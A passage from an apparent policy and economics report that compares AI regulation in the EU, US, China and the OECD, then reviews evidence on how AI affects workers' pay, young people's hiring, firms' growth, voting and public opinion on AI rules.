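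Chinese policy also pursues growth, within limits set by political stability and the Communist Party's authority. Collective welfare includes what people decide together, and Chinese citizens have little say in what counts as social harmony, even though official language about harmony may sound closer to collective welfare than anything in the American plan. The rules on delivery work are stronger evidence of concern for welfare, because they protect a group of low-paid workers from a specific use of software.

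### Harm to groups and to society

The EU Act does have a framework for communal or systemic risk, contrary to the critique. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk to include harm from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Developers of those models must assess and reduce these risks. The wording is odd because a systemic risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", and harm to society is one possible reason for that impact. The explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* has a broader list that includes disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes and economic security.

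Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. For example, mass unemployment might count as a threat to economic security, but the definition does not mention jobs or wages. The definition also covers only the most capable general-purpose models. If a thousand employers bought the same flawed program for screening applicants, the combined effect on job seekers would not be a systemic risk under the Act, although authorities could still act against the program.

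The fundamental rights impact assessment is the main tool for addressing harm to particular groups. Before first using certain high-risk systems, an organization must set out which people and groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and how the organization will respond if that harm occurs. It must then send the results to a regulator. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers.

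If the health insurer in Kasy's example used AI to set premiums, Article 27 would require its assessment to consider the people at high risk as a group, whether or not they had shared their data. But the article does not require the insurer to abandon the system if the assessment finds harm. Most private employers are exempt from the assessment, even if they use AI to decide whom to hire.

Developers' duties have a similar gap, because their risk management needs to cover only risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. A translator's lost pay falls outside this duty because the software has no defect to correct. It would be more accurate for critics to say that the Act covers groups when their safety or rights are at stake but leaves out most harm to their incomes.

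The OECD's 2024 revision mentions risks to human rights and labor rights but doesn't require anyone to assess them. The US plan calls for the government to test advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It doesn't call for similar testing of effects on low-paid workers or minorities, though courts can consider discrimination under older laws. China's security assessments address risks to society as a whole, mainly those officials see as threats to public order.

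### Consent, complaints and the individual

Consent, one of the critics' main targets, plays only a small role in the AI Act. As passed, the Act defines informed consent only for people taking part in real-world tests of AI systems. The 2026 amendment gives consent a larger role by allowing an AI system to produce a sexual image of a person only if that person consents, and few critics of consent would want a different test for such images.

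The critics also object that the Act gives special protection only to people it has labeled vulnerable. The ban on exploiting vulnerability does work this way, although one of its categories, "a specific social or economic situation", could describe a great many people, including those in debt. The ban on manipulation protects everyone. It also covers significant harm to a group, whereas the ban on exploiting vulnerability covers only harm to the person targeted or to another person.

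Remedies are more individual. Any person or organization can complain to a regulator, so a union or charity could do so on behalf of people who lack the time or knowledge. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a company's documents and ask for tests. But the right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by a decision, who must know about it and believe that it harmed them. The Act also creates no right to compensation, so a rejected loan applicant may learn why the bank said no but receive no compensation. Mark and Morison note that the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025.

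In the United States, individuals can bring claims under civil rights and credit laws, but Mark and Morison find that federal policy gives little attention to diffuse harms or to a right to an explanation. The OECD Principles place responsibility on those who build and use AI, and support people's ability to challenge its output. Chinese law combines individual rights with advance control of content, which does not require a complaint.

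### Fines and the power to withdraw a system

European regulators can take AI systems off the market as well as issue fines. If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, *Article 79* of the EU AI Act requires the national authority to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the system from the national market. It can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, or another public interest. The European Commission can ask developers of general-purpose models to restrict or withdraw them.

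These powers cover much of what Ericson and colleagues propose, including suspension and forced redesign. The Act does not itself bar offenders from public contracts or make executives personally liable. China's data protection law goes further on personal liability, letting authorities fine responsible managers and temporarily ban them from senior posts. Authorities can also suspend a company's services.

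The Act's fines are large but might not deter every violation. A large company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or 35 million euros, whichever is higher. If regulators catch one violation in five, as in the earlier example, the expected fine is at most 1.4 percent of turnover. For most other violations the maximum is 3 percent, so the expected fine is at most 0.6 percent. The power to withdraw a system therefore matters a good deal.

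The US plan has no penalties for AI companies. Its closest equivalent is an instruction to federal agencies to restrict AI funding for states whose AI rules they consider burdensome.

### Exceptions for police, borders and national security

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Police can use live face recognition in public to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another serious threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours.

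Under another exception, police, migration and asylum agencies register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot read. The ban on reading emotions covers workplaces and schools but not border posts. The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, so police can still use software to support an assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

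These exceptions seriously weaken the Act's claim to protect people's rights. A government could defend them as serving collective welfare, since everyone benefits when police find a kidnapped child, but migrants bear much of the risk of error and cannot vote on the rules.

### How far wording can settle the matter

The OECD Principles set generous aims but impose weak duties, while Article 1 of the EU Act sounds more favorable to business than the Act's bans do. Even strict duties have little effect if nobody enforces them. The bans became enforceable in August 2025, but about six months later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. It also described enforcement as highly scattered, with different authorities in the same country sometimes responsible for different bans. Companies may have stopped the banned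 practices, or regulators may not have been ready. The preamble to the 2026 amendment mentions delays in setting up national governance, which suggests that regulators' lack of readiness was at least part of the problem.

Comparing one government's law with another's plan can also mislead. The American plan lacks remedies partly because American remedies are in statutes that the plan does not change. Europe's nearest equivalent to the plan is its investment policy, which includes InvestAI, an initiative that aims to raise 200 billion euros. A reader might conclude from InvestAI alone that Europe puts growth first, just as they might conclude from the Civil Rights Act alone that the United States puts fairness first.

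### Three descriptions of the problem

Mark and Morison avoid part of this difficulty by examining many documents from each government. They selected policy papers, draft laws and official statements, mostly from 2020 to early 2025, and focused on how public bodies use algorithms to make decisions. Their method comes from the political theorist Carol Bacchi, who infers what policymakers think the problem is from the solutions they propose, then looks for what that view leaves out.

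They conclude that American policy addresses an "innovation gap". Officials mainly fear that regulation will slow the country down, a fear that predates the present administration. In 1997 the Clinton White House declared that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce. President Biden emphasized safety more but still relied heavily on voluntary commitments. European policy addresses a "trust deficit", on the theory that people will not use AI widely until the law makes it trustworthy. Chinese policy addresses a "stability risk", the danger that uncontrolled algorithms could spread false information or unsettle public opinion.

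The European view is that protection increases trust and trust increases adoption. If that is right, strict rules can serve the market as well as the people they protect, which complicates the charge about growth. Critics could reply that protection then lasts only as long as officials believe it helps business. If people used AI in large numbers without trusting it, officials would no longer need protection to promote adoption.

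Mark and Morison also find that all three governments have softened their approach. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. After industry objected, China issued final rules on generative AI that were lighter than the draft. The evidence for Europe was mostly a change in official language and the withdrawal of the liability directive. The 2026 amendment partly supports their finding. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. But the amendment also added the two new bans.

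Mark and Morison chose prominent documents, which are reasonable evidence of how governments present themselves but weaker evidence of what they do every day. The shared trend toward softening also does not establish that all three now put innovation above accountability, because Europe can relax its rules and still protect people more than the United States does.

### Stories about AI risk

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) considers how beliefs about the future narrow the choices governments think they have, and compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity and calls for an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen argues that technology and free markets can solve every material problem, and that regulation stands in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute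 (DAIR) wants communities to decide what to build and to be free to refuse harmful systems.

Andreessen and DAIR disagree almost completely on market efficiency and collective welfare. Andreessen describes markets as "how we take care of people we don't know", so he treats efficiency as the route to everyone's welfare. DAIR holds that technology should follow community needs, not market demand. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three manifestos nonetheless present the future as largely fixed unless society adopts the one solution each offers. A government that accepts any of these accounts may overlook more modest options, such as watching how a system performs and adjusting the rules.

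Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar thinking in national policies. American officials describe AI as a race that the country must win, which makes regulation look like a handicap. Brazilian policy treats AI as a condition of economic progress, and Russian policy treats it as a strategic asset. Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticize the EU Act for assuming that officials can identify risks in advance and that those risks will stay the same. This criticism is too strong, because the Act requires developers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after selling them and lets the Commission change both the high-risk list and the computing threshold for the most capable models.

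The study describes the stories better than it shows their influence. It analyzes one manifesto from each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. Officials may believe they are in a race, or they may find the story useful because companies and voters already want faster adoption. Interviewing the people who drafted the rules could help distinguish these explanations, as could comparing successive drafts with what each group asked for.

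## Who has gained from AI at work so far

The frameworks mostly leave employers and markets to divide AI's gains, so finding out who has received them requires data on workers and firms. The argument that adoption creates its own supporters depends on the early gains going to people who already have jobs and to the firms that adopt AI. A gain can be higher pay, an easier workday or a larger profit, and most studies measure only one of these.

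### Workers who use AI

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents who worked for a large software company and its contractors. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so they could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Among less skilled and less experienced agents the gain was 30 percent, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

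Agents also seemed to learn from the suggestions, because they stayed more productive even when the software failed. Customers were more polite to them, and fewer new agents quit. The system probably spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, so the best agents supplied much of the know-how and got little in return.

The economists could not observe wages or hiring. A company whose agents resolve 15 percent more issues can serve the same customers with 13 percent fewer agents. It could also raise pay, shorten customers' waits or keep the savings.

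In most experiments in real workplaces, AI raised productivity on the tasks studied by 15 to 30 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But novices do not always benefit most. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes an experiment in which less skilled Kenyan entrepreneurs earned less with an AI assistant than without one, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses.

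Higher output has not yet led to higher pay in the best data available. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than similar non-users, depending on whether their employer encouraged chatbots, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. In the two years after its release, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from non-users', and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The same was true of daily users and of those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

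Among chatbot users who changed occupation, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, partly because they moved into better-paid fields. This group was too small to move the average. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, though people who change occupation often do so for a raise, whether or not they use AI.

Workers may have taken their gains from AI as free time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) used a representative survey of Korean workers and found that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a forty-hour week. Workers took most of this as leisure on the job, and those who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. In Denmark, by contrast, about 85 percent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than one in ten said they took longer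 breaks. The true share taking longer breaks could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit to idling in a survey.

The Danish records end in December 2024, and the customer-support assistant ran on GPT-3, so both studies cover systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Pay may also respond slowly, but Danish employers and employees usually renegotiate it every year, and two rounds had produced no visible raise.

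Bloom and Makridis (2026) report in *The Politics of AI* that American workers with a college degree are twice as likely as those without one to use generative AI at work, and that workers over 50 use it considerably less than younger ones. AI may therefore widen the gap between office workers and manual workers, even if it narrows the gap between new and experienced support agents.

### Firms and their owners

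Estimates of how many American firms use AI vary widely. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau figure of about 20 percent, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) reports 78 percent. Much of the difference arises because the Atlanta figure gives more weight to firms with more employees, which are more likely to use AI.

Evidence linking AI investment to firm growth predates the chatbot boom. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured each firm's investment in AI from its employees' résumés. According to Marciniak's summary in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), they found that American firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, and developed more new products. Larger firms got most of the gains, and industries with more AI investment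 became more concentrated.

In a newer analysis, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) also finds productivity gains. From 2018 to 2024, public firms that increased their AI investment by one standard deviation more than others had productivity growth about one percentage point a year faster, which adds up to about 6 percent over six years. The gains built up gradually and were largest where firms used AI to turn their own knowledge into systems they could reuse. Babina warns that different measures of AI use can lead to different conclusions, since a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring AI specialists.

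In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched 21,559 American firms' spending on generative AI to records of their staff. After adopting AI, the heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10 percent and entry-level employment by 12 percent. Light spenders saw no significant change. The spending data come from customers of Ramp, an expense-management company whose clients are disproportionately technology firms, so the result may not hold for a typical employer. A firm that expects to grow also has both the money for AI and a reason to hire, so the AI spending may not have caused the hiring.

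Most executives had seen little effect from AI by early 2026. Those in the Atlanta survey expected it to raise productivity by 2.25 percent over three years and to cut staff by 1.2 percent. If productivity means output per worker, output would rise by about 1 percent, and roughly half of the productivity gain would go toward employing fewer people.

None of these studies measures how the gain is divided between owners, staff and customers. A rise in market value goes to shareholders, and workers share in it only if they own stock, for example through a pension. If a firm becomes more productive and pays its staff no more, the gain goes to its owners or to its customers through lower prices. Competition affects how much each group gets, so the link between AI investment and concentrated industries is a reason to expect owners to do well.

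### People looking for a first job

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and extended a year later, has the most detailed evidence on young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was thus 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

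Firms mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed for the beginners they did hire. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss. Many who missed out on an office job may have found other work, but the data do not track individuals.

Critics have looked for causes other than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and SIEPR cites two papers finding that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall soon afterward, before ChatGPT's release. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply by the payroll study's researchers, argues that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August 2026 revision supports this argument, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked,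 and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the estimate.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Exposed occupations employ more college graduates, who may have struggled in recent years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The estimates below, all from the revised study, compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

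| Data and period | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Payroll data, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| The same, allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | −9 |
| Payroll data, 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 |
| Payroll data, professional, information and financial services only | −23 |
| National survey, the same industries | −21 |

Controlling for education halves the gap. This may remove confounding, but it may also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The national survey shows almost no gap across the whole economy, with a margin of error that includes zero, but its results for office industries closely match the payroll data. The 19 percent figure therefore describes young Americans in general poorly, but it may be fairly accurate for office industries.

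Government records give some independent support. In *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy and finds signs that some trends shifted around the start of the pandemic. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

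Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish findings are the hardest to reconcile with an AI explanation. They see the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career employment any more than other firms. In Kharazian and colleagues' study, heavy spenders on AI even added entry-level staff. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect adopters to cut more of these jobs. AI could still be reducing hiring if firms expect it to do the work later, or if adopters take business from rivals, which then hire less. The Danish data also stop before AI agents became widely useful. But the simpler explanation is that much of the decline, at least through 2024, had another cause.

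The graduates of 2026 were one of the first classes to look for work after AI use had become widespread. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in national survey data for June, July and August that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not started, added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the result.

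This does not refute the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment can stay flat while good first jobs disappear. SIEPR also reports that recent graduates' unemployment reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. By late 2026, researchers broadly accepted that hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen, but how much of the fall AI had caused remained an open question. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen themselves do not present their figures as estimates of AI's effect.

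### Workers whose tasks AI does

Jackson and Kanik's model predicts falling wages for people who do the same tasks as AI. Freelancers fit that prediction best so far. Marciniak cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text and image generators lost work and earnings after ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. A record of good work did not protect them. Freelancers have no employer to keep paying them when demand falls or to find them other tasks, so clients can replace them one assignment at a time.

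Employees have fared better. SIEPR finds that unemployment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 0.77 percentage points after 2022, slightly less than the 0.85-point rise in the least exposed fifth. But exposure covers both jobs that AI helps with and jobs it takes over. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen separate the two using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In occupations where people mostly used Claude to complete tasks outright, young workers' employment fell. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, while for workers over 40 it was less than 1 point lower. In occupations where people mostly used Claude to support their own work, employment was flat or rising.

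Experience may protect college graduates more than it protects other workers. In occupations with few graduates, the payroll data show workers exposed to AI falling behind up to age 30. Employment also fell more steeply on average for young women than for young men, because more young women worked in the exposed occupations that were shrinking.

AI can also replace tasks without replacing the worker. In *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of more than 26,000 European workers who use computers, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report losing tasks and 10 points more likely to report gaining new ones. Many of those who lost tasks probably also gained new ones as their jobs changed.

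SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent (roughly 38 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent (roughly 113) credited it with a promotion or other advancement. People often don't know why they lost a job or got a promotion, and they can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised. Still, the ratio fits the payroll evidence that AI had displaced few established employees by mid-2026, although 3 percent of the American workforce of about 170 million would be some five million people.

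### What the national figures can show

If firms had gained much more from AI than workers, one might expect the national accounts to show a fall in employees' share of income. Output per hour should also be growing faster if AI had made workers much more productive. But neither figure can separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Workers' share of national income can fall while their pay rises. If national income grows from 100 to 104 and employee compensation from 50 to 51.5, workers' share drops from 50 to 49.5 percent, although their total pay has risen by 3 percent. The share falls whenever non-wage income, such as profits and rents, grows faster than pay. Weak unions and market power could cause this without AI, and profits from selling AI chips could cause it before customers had gained anything from using them.

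Productivity figures are just as hard to interpret. If AI had made 40 percent of workers 4 percent more productive over two years, it would have added about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is a large effect, but no larger than the swings that recessions, recoveries and data revisions regularly produce. The economist Alex Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, nevertheless saw signs of AI in productivity figures that statisticians had revised upward by March. According to SIEPR's more cautious mid-year review, the gains might not be visible yet, partly because firms that adopt a new technology first have to spend time and money reorganizing. When workers use the time they save for leisure on the job, as in Korea, the gain does not appear in output.

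Data center construction also makes it harder to tell who has gained from AI at work. Marciniak counts spending on AI and its infrastructure among the fastest-growing kinds of technology investment. Construction would add to GDP even if the finished data centers stood empty, so that growth is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive. The construction mainly benefits builders, suppliers and shareholders, who don't need to use AI to gain from it.

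### How far the premise holds

The hypothetical company that adopted AI kept sixty workers, who each gained 500, dismissed five others and hired ten fewer beginners. Its owners gained 120,000. The evidence supports some of these assumptions better than others. Firms that invest heavily in AI seem to grow faster, and their owners are the group most likely to have gained money, although nobody has shown how much of the growth AI caused. The Danish evidence suggests that a raise of 500 is too optimistic for the sixty workers. More realistically, they would save about an hour a week and have a less unpleasant job, with larger gains for beginners and for the few who move to better-paid work.

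Dismissals have been rarer than the example assumes, except perhaps among freelancers. The evidence of loss is strongest for entry-level hiring, at least in American offices, but the firms that spend most on AI may not be the ones that stopped hiring beginners. The premise is therefore roughly right about firms and about the advantage of already having a job. It is weakest on ordinary winners, the group defined by modest, steady raises, because those raises have not yet appeared among people who use generative AI. Many of these users have kept their pay and gained some time, but they could lose that time if employers raised their targets.

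## Whether those gains change votes and views on regulation

Even workers who have clearly gained from AI may not defend it politically. People who argue that adoption creates its own supporters often treat three outcomes as one: voting for the party in office, approving of AI, and opposing its regulation. A nurse whose hospital uses AI to cut paperwork might like the software, want the government to test it, and vote against the governing party because of high rents. Studies of voting and studies of attitudes therefore have to be read separately.

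### British workers and earlier digital technology

The most careful evidence on votes concerns computers and software, mostly from before modern AI. Gallego and colleagues used British survey data from 1997 to 2017 that tracked the same people's jobs, pay and party support year after year. They matched about 61,000 workers to the value per employee of their industry's computing and communications equipment, software and databases.

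Their method compares each worker with the same worker in other years in the same industry, and removes changes that affected everybody in a given year. The results therefore cannot come from permanent differences between people, such as bankers earning more than cooks. The table shows the effect of an extra £1,000 of digital investment per worker. Pay is in pence per hour after tax, and the other columns are in percentage points. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

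| Highest qualification | Pay | Support for governing party | Support for Conservatives | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | +35 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Other higher qualification, such as nursing | +19 | +1.2 | +0.5 | (+0.3) |
| A-levels, usually taken at 18 | +5 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| GCSEs, usually taken at 16 | (−1) | +0.7 | (0.0) | (+0.2) |
| Other qualification | −14 | (−0.3) | (−0.4) | (−0.8) |
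| None | −19 | (−0.2) | −0.6 | (+0.1) |

The top three groups made up 61 percent of the sample in 2015, so most workers belonged to a group that gained. The political effects are small. Among 1,000 graduates, about 15 more would support the governing party and 6 more the Conservatives. Effects of this size can still decide a close election, and they could add up as investment continues.

Changes in votes did not follow changes in pay very closely. Hourly pay rose a seventh as much for workers with A-levels as for graduates, but they moved almost as far toward the governing party. Workers with GCSEs also moved toward it, without any raise. Better pay may be only part of the explanation. Gallego and colleagues also allow for psychological effects, such as feeling more capable at work.

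They also tried to separate support for whichever party governs from a preference for the right. The Conservatives benefited mainly after they took office in May 2010. While Labour governed, graduates in digitalizing industries moved toward Labour by about 0.5 points, which could be chance. Winners from digitalization therefore seem to have favored the Conservatives when the party had both a market-friendly platform and a record in office.

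The 1.5-point effect for governing parties may be too high, since it is larger than the separate effects for Labour before 2010 (0.5) and the Conservatives afterward (0.6). A lifelong Conservative counts as an opponent of the government until 2010 and a supporter from then on, without changing their mind. If fast-digitalizing industries employed more such people, the estimate would partly reflect this change in how they are counted. The study also counted Liberal Democrats as government supporters during the 2010–2015 coalition, which could explain part of the difference.

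Other checks support the finding. British governments might have won workers' votes by helping favored industries invest, so the researchers used American investment in the same industries to predict British investment. With this method, the estimated effects on graduates were larger, at 2.2 points for the Conservatives and 2.9 for the governing party, though with wide margins of error. Investment in buildings and other non-digital assets had no comparable effects, so the results do not just reflect working in a thriving industry.

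The study provides little evidence about views on regulation. Graduates in digitalizing industries became less supportive of government intervention in the economy, as did workers with no qualifications, who lost pay. But the questions covered matters such as whether the state should provide jobs, not rules for technology.

For these results to apply to AI, AI would also have to raise pay. Gallego and colleagues found higher pay among educated workers, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no such change among Danish chatbot users through 2024. The British sample mostly leaves out people who cannot find a first job, the group for whom the evidence of loss from AI is strongest.

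### AI hiring and the 2024 presidential election

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the Democratic share of the presidential vote changed more between 2020 and 2024 in American counties where demand for AI skills had grown more. It measures that demand with a shift-share design, a common method for studying a broad economic change that affects some places more than others.

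The "shift" is a change in each occupation, usually measured nationally. The "share" is the proportion of a county's workers who were in that occupation beforehand. If the percentage of accounting vacancies that are AI jobs rises by one point, a county where accountants hold 10 percent of jobs gets an exposure of 0.1 points, and a county where they hold 2 percent gets 0.02. The county's total exposure is the sum across all occupations.

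The method is appealing because one county has little influence on a national trend, so its exposure should not depend on what else is happening there. The result is still misleading if voters in counties with many accountants would have changed their votes anyway, perhaps because those counties also have many graduates. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but they can adjust only for the ones they measure.

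Antoniades and colleagues combined job shares from around 2009 with changes in job advertisements to measure what they call labor-market tightness due to AI. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points and made a county 6.4 points more likely to flip to the Democrats.

AI hiring could raise a county's Democratic vote in two ways. The first is economic voting. Moderate voters may have rewarded President Biden's party for a good local economy. In survey data, moderates in places with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed, thought better of the economy and approved of Biden more. The second is a composition effect. AI jobs may attract graduates, who tend to vote Democratic, which would change the county's vote even if nobody's gains changed their mind.

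The evidence for the composition effect is mixed. In a survey that followed about 6,000 people, those who moved to districts with more AI hiring were indeed more educated, but they were no more likely to call themselves liberal. AI hiring was linked to identifying as a Democrat among people who stayed put, but not among those who had moved.

The main estimate, a 3.4-point gain in the Democratic share for each standard deviation of AI hiring, is implausibly large. One standard deviation is only about ten extra AI jobs per 10,000 advertised, while 3.4 points is 1,700 votes in a county that casts 50,000. The average county scored 2.1 standard deviations and the highest scored 10.1. If the estimate were correct, AI hiring would have added about 7 points to the Democratic share in the average county and 34 points in the most exposed one.

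There also seems to be a problem with the election data. The paper's summary statistics show the Democratic share rising by an average of 5 points per county between 2020 and 2024, with a maximum rise of 71 points. In the actual election, the party's national share fell by about 3 points, and it did worse in most counties. The paper combines results from several sources, and a mismatch between them could be the cause. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 3.4-point estimate of AI's effect on the vote is not reliable.

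The design is also weaker than a standard shift-share design because the researchers measured the shift separately in each county. A local boom could lead employers to advertise AI jobs and voters to reward the president, even if AI had nothing to do with the boom. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which the researchers argue was a surprise, does not solve this problem, because it surprised every county at once and so does not explain why some hired more than others. Their measure also covers changes from 2019 to 2023, mostly before the release.

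Labor-market tightness normally means the number of vacancies per job seeker. In this measure the job seekers cancel out, leaving AI's share of vacancies:

(AI vacancies / job seekers) ÷ (all vacancies / job seekers) = AI vacancies / all vacancies

The measure can therefore rise while jobs become harder to find. If a county goes from 1,000 vacancies, 5 of them in AI, to 500 vacancies, 3 of them in AI, AI's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. That counts as an increase in tightness of roughly one standard deviation.

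Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of adoption. The list of AI skills included general tools such as Kubernetes, which companies use to run many kinds of software. Antoniades and colleagues found similar results with and without computer occupations, which helps with this problem. It does not help with adoption that job advertisements miss, such as when a law firm buys a chatbot for all its staff without advertising for anyone with AI skills.

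A further check used the 2016 and 2020 elections, held before AI use was widespread. The effect on vote share was close to zero, as expected. But counties with more AI hiring were already 2.7 points more likely to flip to the Democrats, a statistically significant result that suggests something other than AI use was influencing votes there.

In 2024 the Democrats were both the party of the left and the party in the White House, so even a correct estimate could not show whether AI helps the left or helps whoever is in office. An election with Republicans in the White House, such as the November 2026 midterms, would help to separate the two, although midterms draw a different electorate. The result would also be a problem for the argument that people who gain from AI will protect its deployment. Biden had put more emphasis on AI safety than Trump, so voters who rewarded the governing party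 for AI-driven growth would have been voting for the side more inclined to regulate AI.

### What the public wants from AI rules

Opinion polls measure views on AI more directly, and they show that most Americans are uneasy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults hold that view, while 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. It describes an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on October 8. About eight in ten respondents said it was highly important for the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

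Other polls from 2026 found similar results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent, with 2 percent saying "too slowly" and 16 percent unsure. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71 percent), Republicans (66 percent) and independents (59 percent) said "too quickly."

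This agreement makes it hard for voters to act on their views. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Whether voters want AI to move faster or slower, they cannot easily tell which party to choose.

Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also different from supporting a particular rule. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested preferences about rules in an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals. The proposals differed at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Each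 feature varied independently, so its effect on people's choices could be measured separately.

People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 percent of the time and proposals aimed at innovation roughly 44 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Respondents in every country chose safety more often, although in China the difference could be due to chance. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules.

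People had no clear preference between government rules and company self-regulation for AI in the workplace, but they preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare. The public may therefore be more open to letting employers use AI without government rules than its general support for regulation suggests, though it still favored safety over innovation at work.

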